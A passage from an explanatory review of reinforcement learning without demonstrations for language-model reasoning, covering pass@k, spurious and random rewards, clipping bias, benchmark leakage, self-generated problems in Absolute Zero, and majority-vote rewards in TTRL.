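But pass@1024 could also rise early in training without any improvement in the model's mathematics. A base model often fails to give its answer in the expected form, or does not answer at all, and zero RL corrects this within the first few hundred steps. The levelling off is ambiguous too, because a model that already solves nearly every problem on a test within 1,024 attempts has little room to improve. A fair test would use a prompt that gets the base model to answer properly, and problems that it still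 fails with that prompt.

Yue's run on Qwen2.5-7B offers weak support for the two phases. On MATH-500, pass@256 rose by one point in the first 150 steps and then fell, while on the harder Omni-MATH problems it only fell. The two teams' models differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred, and a larger model may have more unused ability that training can bring out.

Tang and colleagues write that zero RL can build only on knowledge from pretraining and cannot invent a proof technique missing from that data. Their experiments do not test this claim, since they did not remove any technique from the pretraining data. They use "discovery" to mean reaching what was already latent in the model, which is less than most people would take the word to mean.

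### Problems at the edge give no signal

One obstacle to solving new problems is that GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer sampled for a problem is wrong. As a result, the model usually learns nothing from the problems that would extend what it can solve.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make such problems usable. They had a model attempt each training problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by the number of attempts needed for the first success. "Frontier" problems took 33 to 256 attempts, and "beyond" problems remained unsolved. The researchers chose the 10 problems in each of these groups that were closest to the limit of the model's ability, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's reasoning traces for these 20. Then they ran ordinary GRPO on a range of problems matched to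 the model's level. They ran this cycle three times, each time measuring again what the model could solve.

Over five starting models and three tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500), average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. Plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the clearest case of a base model among the five, the results were:

| Test | Base model, pass@256 | Plain reinforcement learning | With teacher and curriculum |
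|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 52.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 45.6 |
| MATH-500 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 95.9 |

The comparison supports the idea that reinforcement learning can use a hard problem only once there is a successful attempt at it. But a teacher supplied those attempts, so this is not zero RL, and the gain is not evidence that trial and error alone finds new solutions. Three of the five starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B) had also been fine-tuned before the experiment.

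Some of the starting scores look suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen's team used to judge mathematical reasoning, solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 on one attempt here. Kou and colleagues had measured 89.5% for an older and larger model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The test conditions probably prevented the newer model from finishing its answers or presenting them properly, so part of the improvement after training may come from adapting to those conditions.

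Cai and colleagues also counted individual problems. The starting models failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, and the trained versions solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved. Chance accounts for some of the changes in both directions, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing every time in any given 256.

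Plain reinforcement learning sometimes worked in this experiment. With Qwen3-8B, it raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. Whether plain reinforcement learning expands or shrinks the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend on the model and the test conditions.

### What a large k can settle

Pass@k at large k can show that a model is able to solve problems on which it scores low. Comparing pass@k on the same problems before and after training can also show that training has made some solutions rarer. Yue's results establish both for several small and medium-sized models.

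Pass@k cannot show that a problem is impossible for a model. After 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be above 1%, since a model with a 1% success rate has about an 8% chance of failing 256 times. Yue and colleagues also note that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large. Whether a solution counts as present in the base model therefore depends on how many attempts one regards as practical, which depends partly on the available budget.

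The sampling settings also affect measured coverage. Both Yue's and Zhang's teams used a common cutoff that keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%. If training raises one token's probability to 96%, the cutoff removes every alternative, and the trained model can never take another route from that point. Zhang's team tried several temperatures and could not restore the trained model's coverage, but it left the cutoff in place. Trained models may still be able to solve some of the problems they seem to have lost, using tokens that the cutoff removes.

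A high pass@256 is also of limited use to someone who cannot check the answers. With 16 attempts per problem, Zhang's 4-billion-parameter base model found a right answer to 36.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. Its most common answer was right on 16.7% of them, against 26.7% for the trained model. Even if reinforcement learning only makes the model more likely to give right answers it could already find, it does some of the selecting that a user of the base model would otherwise have to do.

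None of these tests can distinguish a solution that the base model could already produce on rare occasions from one that it gained through reinforcement learning. Researchers would have to know what the base model learned during pretraining to make that distinction, so some have begun to train models from scratch on data they control completely.

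## How much depends on what the base model was pretrained on?

DeepSeek's claim that R1-Zero learned without demonstrations covers only the last stage of its training. In a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's researchers say that before that stage they pretrained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data (text generated by a model for use in training). However, they noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and they accept that the base model may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly.

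Pretraining has the same next-token objective as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so R1-Zero's base model had already learned from demonstrations scattered through its web data. DeepSeek saved a substantial amount by not having people write and select solutions for the model to copy, but this does not mean that the model learned to reason without human examples.

The answers from OpenAI's models are a less direct human influence, since OpenAI had trained those models on human-written responses and human rankings. DeepSeek does not estimate how many of these answers were in the pretraining text. That text dates from July 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so the answers most likely came from ordinary chat models. They are therefore unlikely to include long traces in which a model repeatedly corrects itself.

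### Why the base model has to succeed sometimes

The arithmetic behind pass@k also shows how often GRPO has a right answer to reinforce. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one right answer. At a rate of one in a million, about one group in 62,500 does. R1-Zero's whole training run lasted eight days and contained about 333,000 groups, so at that rate only about five of them would have included a right answer.

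R1-Zero started from a much better position, with 15.6% accuracy on AIME 2024 before reinforcement learning. If it had solved every training question at that rate, 93% of the groups of sampled answers would have contained at least one correct answer.

A model with random weights would practically never succeed. Suppose its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, all about equally likely, and writing "6" inside the required box takes five particular tokens in a row. The chance of this at any given position is 1 in 10²⁵. An answer of 32,768 tokens has almost that many positions, so the chance per answer is about 3 in 10²¹. Over all 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's run, the chance of at least one success would be less than one in 50 trillion. If the model did succeed, GRPO would reinforce thousands of random tokens along with the five that mattered.

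Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. But its initial success rate is a poor predictor of how much it will improve.

### The same training on Qwen and Llama

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models with about 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. In this game, the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models had similarly low scores at first. After the same 250 steps of PPO, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama 30%.

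The researchers suspected that the models approached problems differently. They used GPT-4o-mini to check the models' answers for four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (breaking the problem into smaller steps) and backward chaining (working backwards from the target).

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model more than twenty times its size.

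To test whether these behaviours caused the gap, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, this version of Llama did as well as Qwen or better. In two control experiments, they fine-tuned Llama on empty reasoning or on placeholder text as long as the real solutions. Those versions stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer output alone was not enough to close the gap.

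Llama did just as well after reinforcement learning when the researchers used only examples that showed the right behaviours but reached wrong answers as with correct ones. This makes sense because the reward depends on whether the answer is right, so the model can unlearn wrong answers, but the algorithm cannot reinforce a way of searching that the model never tries. In the version fine-tuned on all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two.

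Fine-tuning on Claude's solutions is a cold start, so this version of Llama is not an example of zero RL. The researchers therefore also changed the pretraining data. They examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. They then built two datasets of 8.3 million tokens each from one of the collections, one rich in the four behaviours and one with very few, and used Qwen2.5-32B to rewrite both as questions followed by thoughts and answers. Llama matched Qwen in reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the rich dataset, but improved much less after pretraining on the other.

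The comparison is convincing because the two datasets had the same size and format. It also suggests that a small amount of text can have a large effect if it is concentrated enough, since 8.3 million tokens is less than a millionth of DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data. However, solving Countdown consists almost entirely of trying combinations and discarding those that fail, so good search habits may help less on problems that also require mathematical knowledge.

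### Random and wrong rewards

If a base model already has useful habits, reinforcement learning might bring them out even with a poor reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took this idea to an extreme. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using five different rewards, some of which had nothing to do with whether the answer was right. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The table shows how much it gained with each reward:

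| Reward | When an answer earned 1 point | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | It matched the known answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | It matched the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answer | It matched a most common answer that was wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | Half the time, by chance | 21.4 points |
| Format | It contained something inside a box | 13.8 points |

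Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, but they mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family. Meta's Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI, hardly improved or got worse with random or wrong rewards. OLMo 2 improved substantially only when the reward depended on the correct answer.

The researchers traced much of Qwen's gain to its tendency to write Python programs that it could not run. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, generated the "output" 10.816653826391969 itself, and then gave the correct answer, 3√13.

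Answers that used code, a habit Shao and colleagues call code reasoning, were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the latter, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) The share of answers with code rose to around 90% or more under every reward. Averaged over the rewards, about 58% of the gain in accuracy came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

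Prompting can produce the same effect without any training. When the researchers made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the model's score rose by 15 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6 points with the same opening, because it had no useful habit of solving problems with Python. The team's blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from adding an irrelevant prompt. A score that irrelevant text can change this much is an unreliable baseline for measuring what training adds.

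Code reasoning does not explain all of the gains. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model still gained as much on MATH-500, though less on harder tests. Rewarding correct answers also still worked under this restriction. Without it, the model rewarded for correct answers used code much more at first, then less as it got better at reasoning in ordinary language. This suggests that correct rewards taught the model something that spurious rewards did not.

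### How noise can favour existing habits

Rewarding wrong answers can help because many of them come from mostly sound reasoning with a slip at the end. It is harder to explain why random rewards help. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so random rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, and these changes should cancel out.

Clipping upsets this balance. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate the effect in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with a clipping range of 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote the answer, clipping blocks updates that would raise the probability further once it is above 0.6, or lower it further once it is below 0.4. Clipping still allows updates back toward 0.5, so the probability tends to stay near that value.

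A token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach its upper clipping limit of 1.02, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore never blocks increases in the token's probability, but it does block further decreases once the probability is below 0.68. On average, the token becomes more likely, regardless of the rewards. The same imbalance led the ByteDance team to raise the upper limit in DAPO.

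Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by turning off clipping in three ways. Without clipping, random rewards no longer reliably raised the score or the use of code over 650 steps. Some runs still improved and others got worse, apparently by chance. The original paper of June 2025 left the exact mechanism to future work, but the revised version of February 2026 presents clipping bias as the explanation.

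*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a somewhat different explanation, in which clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. This could improve scores if the model's most likely answers are better than its average ones. Under either explanation, the gain depends on what the model already tends to do, so it is weak evidence about what a model can learn from reinforcement learning.

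### Had the model seen the test problems?

Some of what Qwen already tended to do may have been to recite answers. Wu and colleagues gave several models only the first part of a test problem and asked them to continue. From "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B correctly supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect $n$-th power, and then solved it. The table shows how often three models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly when given its first 60%:

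| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a US competition) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each question, so the problems were very likely in its pretraining data. This ability to answer from partial questions disappears on tests released after the Qwen2.5 models.

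The researchers then created problems that no model could have seen. A program strung together random arithmetic operations, such as

$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2$$

which equals about 8586.000365. Models almost never reproduce all the decimals in such an answer, so with a right-or-wrong reward there was too little success to learn from. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead:

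$$r = 1 - 0.5\cdot\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\cdot\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the true answer, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8,586 earns 0.9998 and one of 8,600 earns about 0.5, although both would fail an exact check. Partial credit is therefore another way to get learning started when right answers are rare, if a program can measure how close an answer is.

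Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on 700 of these problems at a time and tested on 300 others, improved steadily when the reward was correct. Its average score ended up higher than the untrained model's score from the best of 16 attempts at each problem. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and inverting the correct reward quickly ruined the model's performance.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500 come from memorised answers. The tests with partial questions are strong evidence that the problems leaked into the model's training data. The experiment with random arithmetic is weaker evidence that leakage explains the gains, because competition problems and long calculations also differ in ways other than whether the model has seen them. For example, the model may have had no better method of long calculation that random rewards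 could bring out.

Shao's team also changed the numbers in benchmark problems and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still solved them, which a model that only recited stored answers could not do. Code reasoning and memorisation probably both contributed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network and describes particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts as leaked any question that the model gets right only after training, which assumes part of what it sets out to show.

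### Which results are in doubt

These findings cast the most doubt on papers that report large gains for Qwen2.5 from little or no feedback, measured mainly on MATH-500 or AIME 2024. Shao's team reran two such methods on other models. One rewards the model for matching its own majority vote on the test problems, and the other trains on a single example. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often failed to improve the others.

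The size of many zero-RL gains is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much better on MATH-500 without the official chat template, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from training only returned it to that level. In a review of such claims, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

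Leakage could also affect the debate over whether training lets a model solve new problems. If a base model has memorised a solution, it will probably produce it at some point in hundreds of attempts, so its coverage will overstate its reasoning ability. This might exaggerate Yue and colleagues' case for sharpening, which used Qwen2.5 models. But their base model also overtook the trained one on Minerva, where Wu's test found almost no sign of memorisation, at least in the smaller Qwen models. Leakage is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the base model overtook the trained one.

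These studies give fairly little reason to doubt R1-Zero's results. None of them tested DeepSeek-V3-Base for memorised problems, but its pretraining data ended before the Chinese olympiad CNMO 2024, on which R1-Zero also did well. The clipping effect may also have been weaker in DeepSeek's training. With the clipping range of 10 that DeepSeek used in the first round of reinforcement learning on R1, a token that was already likely would never be clipped in either direction. *DeepSeek-R1* does not give the value used for R1-Zero.

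The finding that correct rewards can improve mathematical reasoning still holds for OLMo 2, for Mistral-Small-24B in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, and for Qwen on Wu's freshly generated arithmetic. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data cutoff, Shao's team found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

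### Preparing Llama for reinforcement learning

Neither Alibaba nor Meta has published its pretraining data in full, so comparing Qwen with Llama cannot show which part of Qwen's pretraining made it respond differently to reinforcement learning. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to turn Llama into a model that responds as Qwen does.

Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B responded differently to the same GRPO setup, with 16 answers per question. Qwen improved on tests from grade-school to competition level, and its correct answers gradually grew longer. Llama barely improved and got worse on GSM8K. Its answers usually started with a box for the final result, before any reasoning, and then repeated themselves until they reached the 4,096-token limit.

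Next, the researchers gave Llama additional mid-training, usually on 20 billion tokens, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. They varied the data to see which ingredients mattered:

| Mid-training data | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| FineMath-4plus (mathematical web pages) | Little gain, with answers repeating up to the limit |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro (higher-quality web pages) | Large gain |
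| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% short worked solutions | No further gain |
| The same with 1% general instructions added | Further gain after about 200 steps |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% long reasoning traces | Large further gain, but unstable training |

Before reinforcement learning, Llama mid-trained on web pages from MegaMath-Web-Pro did only slightly better than Llama mid-trained on FineMath-4plus, but it did much better afterwards. More mid-training, up to 100 billion tokens, also improved the results of reinforcement learning, often without visibly improving the base model first. A base model's accuracy is therefore an unreliable way to choose one for zero RL.

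For their final models, Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, then made three versions by training it on another 20 billion that included short solutions, long traces or both. After reinforcement learning, these models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Wang's team credits the first 200 billion tokens with an improvement of 10% to 20% across 14 mathematical tests.

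This is strong evidence that Llama's weakness came from its data rather than its size or design. It also shows that other models can help produce the training data before zero RL officially begins. The long traces came from OpenR1-Math-220K, a collection of solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had generated, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had cleaned up the web pages in the team's largest dataset. A model prepared this way goes through no separate fine-tuning stage, but it has already trained on another reasoning model's solutions.

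### A model whose whole education is known

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided unknown pretraining data by training small models from scratch. Each model had 100 million weights and learned from 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. The researchers controlled how many arithmetic operations each problem needed and what its story was about, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They accepted a solution only if every step and the final answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

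In one experiment, researchers pretrained a base model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of several difficulty ranges and measured pass@128, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy but did not raise pass@128, regardless of which range the samples came from. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern, called sharpening, in much larger models.

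Beyond the pretraining range, however, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 both on those problems, which the base model could occasionally solve, and on problems with 15 to 20, which it could hardly solve at all. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard worked less well. The researchers argue that this reconciles the conflicting findings on sharpening and discovery, because studies that found only sharpening mostly used problems already covered in pretraining.

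Their explanation is plausible, but the new problems required the model to combine operations it could already perform into longer chains. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can extend a skill, but not whether it can create one the model lacks.

Another experiment tested this more directly by varying how much of the pretraining data came from a particular story setting. During pretraining, the model saw problems of all lengths in one setting but only the simplest, with two operations, in a second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the second setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skills to it. At 1%, the model succeeded even on the hardest problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

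The jump between 0.1% and 1% is consistent with GRPO needing some correct answers to learn from. A model that cannot handle even the basic steps in a new setting will get every answer in a group wrong, while one that knows them can sometimes combine them correctly. However, 1% of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens, many times more than a person could read about one kind of word problem. The threshold could be very different for a model with thousands of times more weights, trained on varied human text.

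Zhang, Neubig and Yue also compared reinforcement learning alone with mid-training followed by reinforcement learning, using the same total amount of computation for each. During mid-training, the models copied solutions at the edge of their ability. The combination did 10.8% better on the hardest problems, so for these models, combining demonstrations with trial and error was more efficient than trial and error alone.

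### What OLMo 3 adds

The Allen Institute for AI has published OLMo 3's training data as well as its intermediate versions. Kou and colleagues measured the accuracy of these versions on MATH-500:

| Version of the 7-billion-weight model | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| After ordinary pretraining | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 51.2% |
| After zero RL | 84.9% |

The stages between ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning added about 51 points, and zero RL added about 33. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the starting score of 0.1% probably reflects a failure to answer in the expected form as well as a lack of mathematical skill. Still, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would get at least one right answer in only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts, so the same training is far more productive when it starts from the finished base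 model.

To measure how much the reasoning traces in the mid-training data matter, researchers would need to repeat the reinforcement learning on a base model that had the same mid-training without those traces. OLMo 3's published data makes this possible and also lets them check whether test problems leaked into the training text.

The question is becoming more important because other developers also put reasoning data into pretraining. Kou and colleagues list Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base and SmolLM3-3B-Base among the models pretrained on such data, and both already write "wait" more than four times per 1,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from whatever reasoning happened to be on the web. Zero RL from one of these newer base models still skips the fine-tuning stage, but the model has already learned from reasoning traces selected for its pretraining.

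## Which human inputs remain, and can they be removed?

Zero RL leaves out worked solutions, but people still supply the text for pretraining, the questions, the reference answers or tests, the program that checks each attempt, the prompt template and the choice of subjects. Since 2025, researchers have tried to remove most of these inputs, usually one or two at a time.

### What R1-Zero had and AlphaGo Zero did not

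AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, needed much less:

| Human input | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books | None, since the weights were random |
| Tasks | Questions, mostly from exams, competitions and the web | None, since positions came from its own games |
| Correct answers | Reference answers, and tests for code | None, since every game produced a winner |
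| Checker | Programs that compare answers or run tests | A rule for scoring the final board |
| Output format | A template and a reward for using its tags | The legal moves and the grid shape of the board |
| Subject | Mathematics, programming, science and logic | Go |
| Other design choices | Group size, length limits, reward formula | Search method, network design, symmetries of the board |

In Go, one short set of rules determines which positions can arise, which moves are legal and who has won. No such set of rules covers chemistry or word problems, so DeepSeek had to put together the questions, the answers and the checks separately.

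*DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 reasoning questions in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, along with 8,000 bugs to fix from real software projects. Computer programs generated some of the logic puzzles, such as ciphers and arithmetic games, so people did not write every question.

Tests for code can also depend indirectly on human work, even when people don't write them. In preparing R1, DeepSeek used several thousand problems whose tests the contest sites had not published, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new tests. The researchers filtered these using contestants' submissions. They threw out tests that correct submissions failed, then chose the ones that exposed mistakes in incorrect submissions.

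The human input in the last row of the table is easy to overlook. Tang and colleagues write that Ring-Zero's training used no human-annotated data, but before their experiments they decided that a good reasoning trace should be easy to follow, useful for teaching a weaker model, and short. They then added training stages to produce such traces.

The format reward is the easiest human input to remove, since Hu and colleagues found that their models learned the expected structure without it. The training questions are harder to replace.

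### A model that writes its own programming problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model both propose problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the output that the program produces. Take a program that squares a number and adds up the digits of the result. For the input 12, the square is 144 and the output is 9. The model practises three kinds of problem:

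- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 12, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 9, find an input that produces it. Both 12 and 3 would be correct.
- **Induction:** given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. It must also work on examples that the model has not seen.

The proposer writes the program and the input, and a Python interpreter runs the program on that input to find the output, so no person or model has to supply the correct answer. The interpreter also filters out programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice.

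The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate over several attempts, then

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Problems that the solver always or never solves receive no reward, which makes sense because the solver would learn little from them. The formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a problem solved once receives 0.875 and a problem solved four times receives 0.5. The formula would also reward problems that are hard but not instructive, such as a long series of multiplications.

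The loop began with one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. The researchers say that the base model could have started without it.

The table compares the results with those of models that practised on human-collected mathematics problems. The scores are averages over three coding tests and six mathematics tests, and the last column is the average of the two:

| Model with 7 billion weights | Practice problems | Coding | Mathematics | Combined |
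|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| + Absolute Zero | Its own | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| + SimpleRL-Zoo | Human-collected | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| + Open-Reasoner-Zero | Human-collected | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| + Absolute Zero | Its own | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beats all earlier zero-RL models of this size on the combined score. That model started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, which had extra pretraining on code. When their method and Open-Reasoner-Zero both start from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero scores higher. Even so, a model whose RL training included no mathematics problems came close to models whose RL training included thousands.

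The researchers also report that training models on coding problems the models generated themselves raised their mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points, while models trained on human-collected coding problems gained only 0.65 points on average. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because four of the six models trained on human-collected problems started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The two that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder gained about 4 points, which is still far less than 15.2.

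As in other zero-RL runs, the base model mattered a lot. The combined score rose by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. On tests that resemble the training problems, the smallest model stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the larger two kept improving. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, and its mathematics score rose from 3.4 to 6.8. The Llama model also occasionally wrote disturbing reasoning, which the researchers call an "uh-oh moment" and take as a reason to work on safer training.

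Zhao and colleagues compare their method to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. The comparison is apt in one respect, because the interpreter, like the rules of Go, can produce any number of problems and never gives a wrong answer. But in Go, winning measures progress, whereas in *Absolute Zero* people had to choose the three kinds of problem and a formula for which problems are worth practising. The model also needed to know Python, which it had learned from code that people wrote.

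### Replacing the answer key with a vote

Many questions come without a reference answer and cannot be checked by running a program. For these, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, derives the reward from the model's own answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common one is treated as correct. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64, with a reward of 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

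The researchers trained the models on the test questions, without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Mistral-Nemo, an instruction-tuned model, fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME 2024.

The method works when the majority is right and backfires when many answers share a mistake. Suppose a model attempts the problem about Beth's cookies 16 times. Seven attempts work out that there are 96 cookies and forget to divide them among the 16 people, five correctly answer 6, and the other four give four different wrong answers. The advantages are then:

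| Answer | Attempts | Advantage with the answer key | Advantage with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 7 | −0.67 | +1.13 |
| 6 | 5 | +1.48 | −0.88 |
| Others | 4 | −0.67 | −0.88 |

The vote makes 96 more likely and 6 less likely. At the next attempt the majority for 96 will probably be larger, and after enough updates the model may never answer 6 again.

Zuo and colleagues argue that a wrong majority vote does less damage than one might expect. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was initially right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most differed from the majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0.

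However, the share of correct rewards does not show where the errors fall. If the correct answer is 6, and 3 of 16 attempts give 96, one gives 6 and twelve give other wrong answers, 75% of the rewards are correct. But training encourages only 96, which is wrong. The scattered mistakes help the model learn what to avoid, but they do not help it find the right answer.

Some of the gains in *TTRL* probably have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved a smaller share of the easiest problems in MATH-500 (25.9%) than of the medium ones (36.3%), which suggests that it often failed for reasons other than mathematical difficulty. After training on the easiest problems, its accuracy rose to 71.2% and its answers shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 600. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the model may largely have learned to finish within the limit. On the hardest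 problems, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points.

In *TTRL*, the trained model was more accurate than its original vote, in one case by more than 20 points. This is possible because the researchers take a new vote at every step, so the votes can improve along with the model.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through this kind of training. Over three models and two tests, 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% got worse. The results on MATH-500 depended heavily on the model:

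| Model | Accuracy before and after | Problems learned | Problems that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% → 52.1% | 0.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% → 81.0% | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% → 89.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

For Llama, the right answer at first won about 58% of the votes on problems that the model later got wrong or did worse on. By the last third of training, it won almost none, and the problems rarely recovered after that. Llama's average accuracy still rose, so its gains on other problems must have outweighed these losses. "Learned" is also a stricter category than "got worse", since it requires going from failure to success, while "got worse" includes smaller changes. But the figures for Qwen3-4B show that a large gain can come almost entirely from problems a model could already solve.

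Lin and colleagues reduce the damage by giving less weight to unstable votes, slightly rewarding common minority answers, and skipping some updates when a contested answer becomes dominant. These changes raised Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.1% to 57.3%, but none of them provides information about which answer is right. Wu, Tan and colleagues note in *Beyond Majority Voting* that right answers to complex problems are often in the minority.

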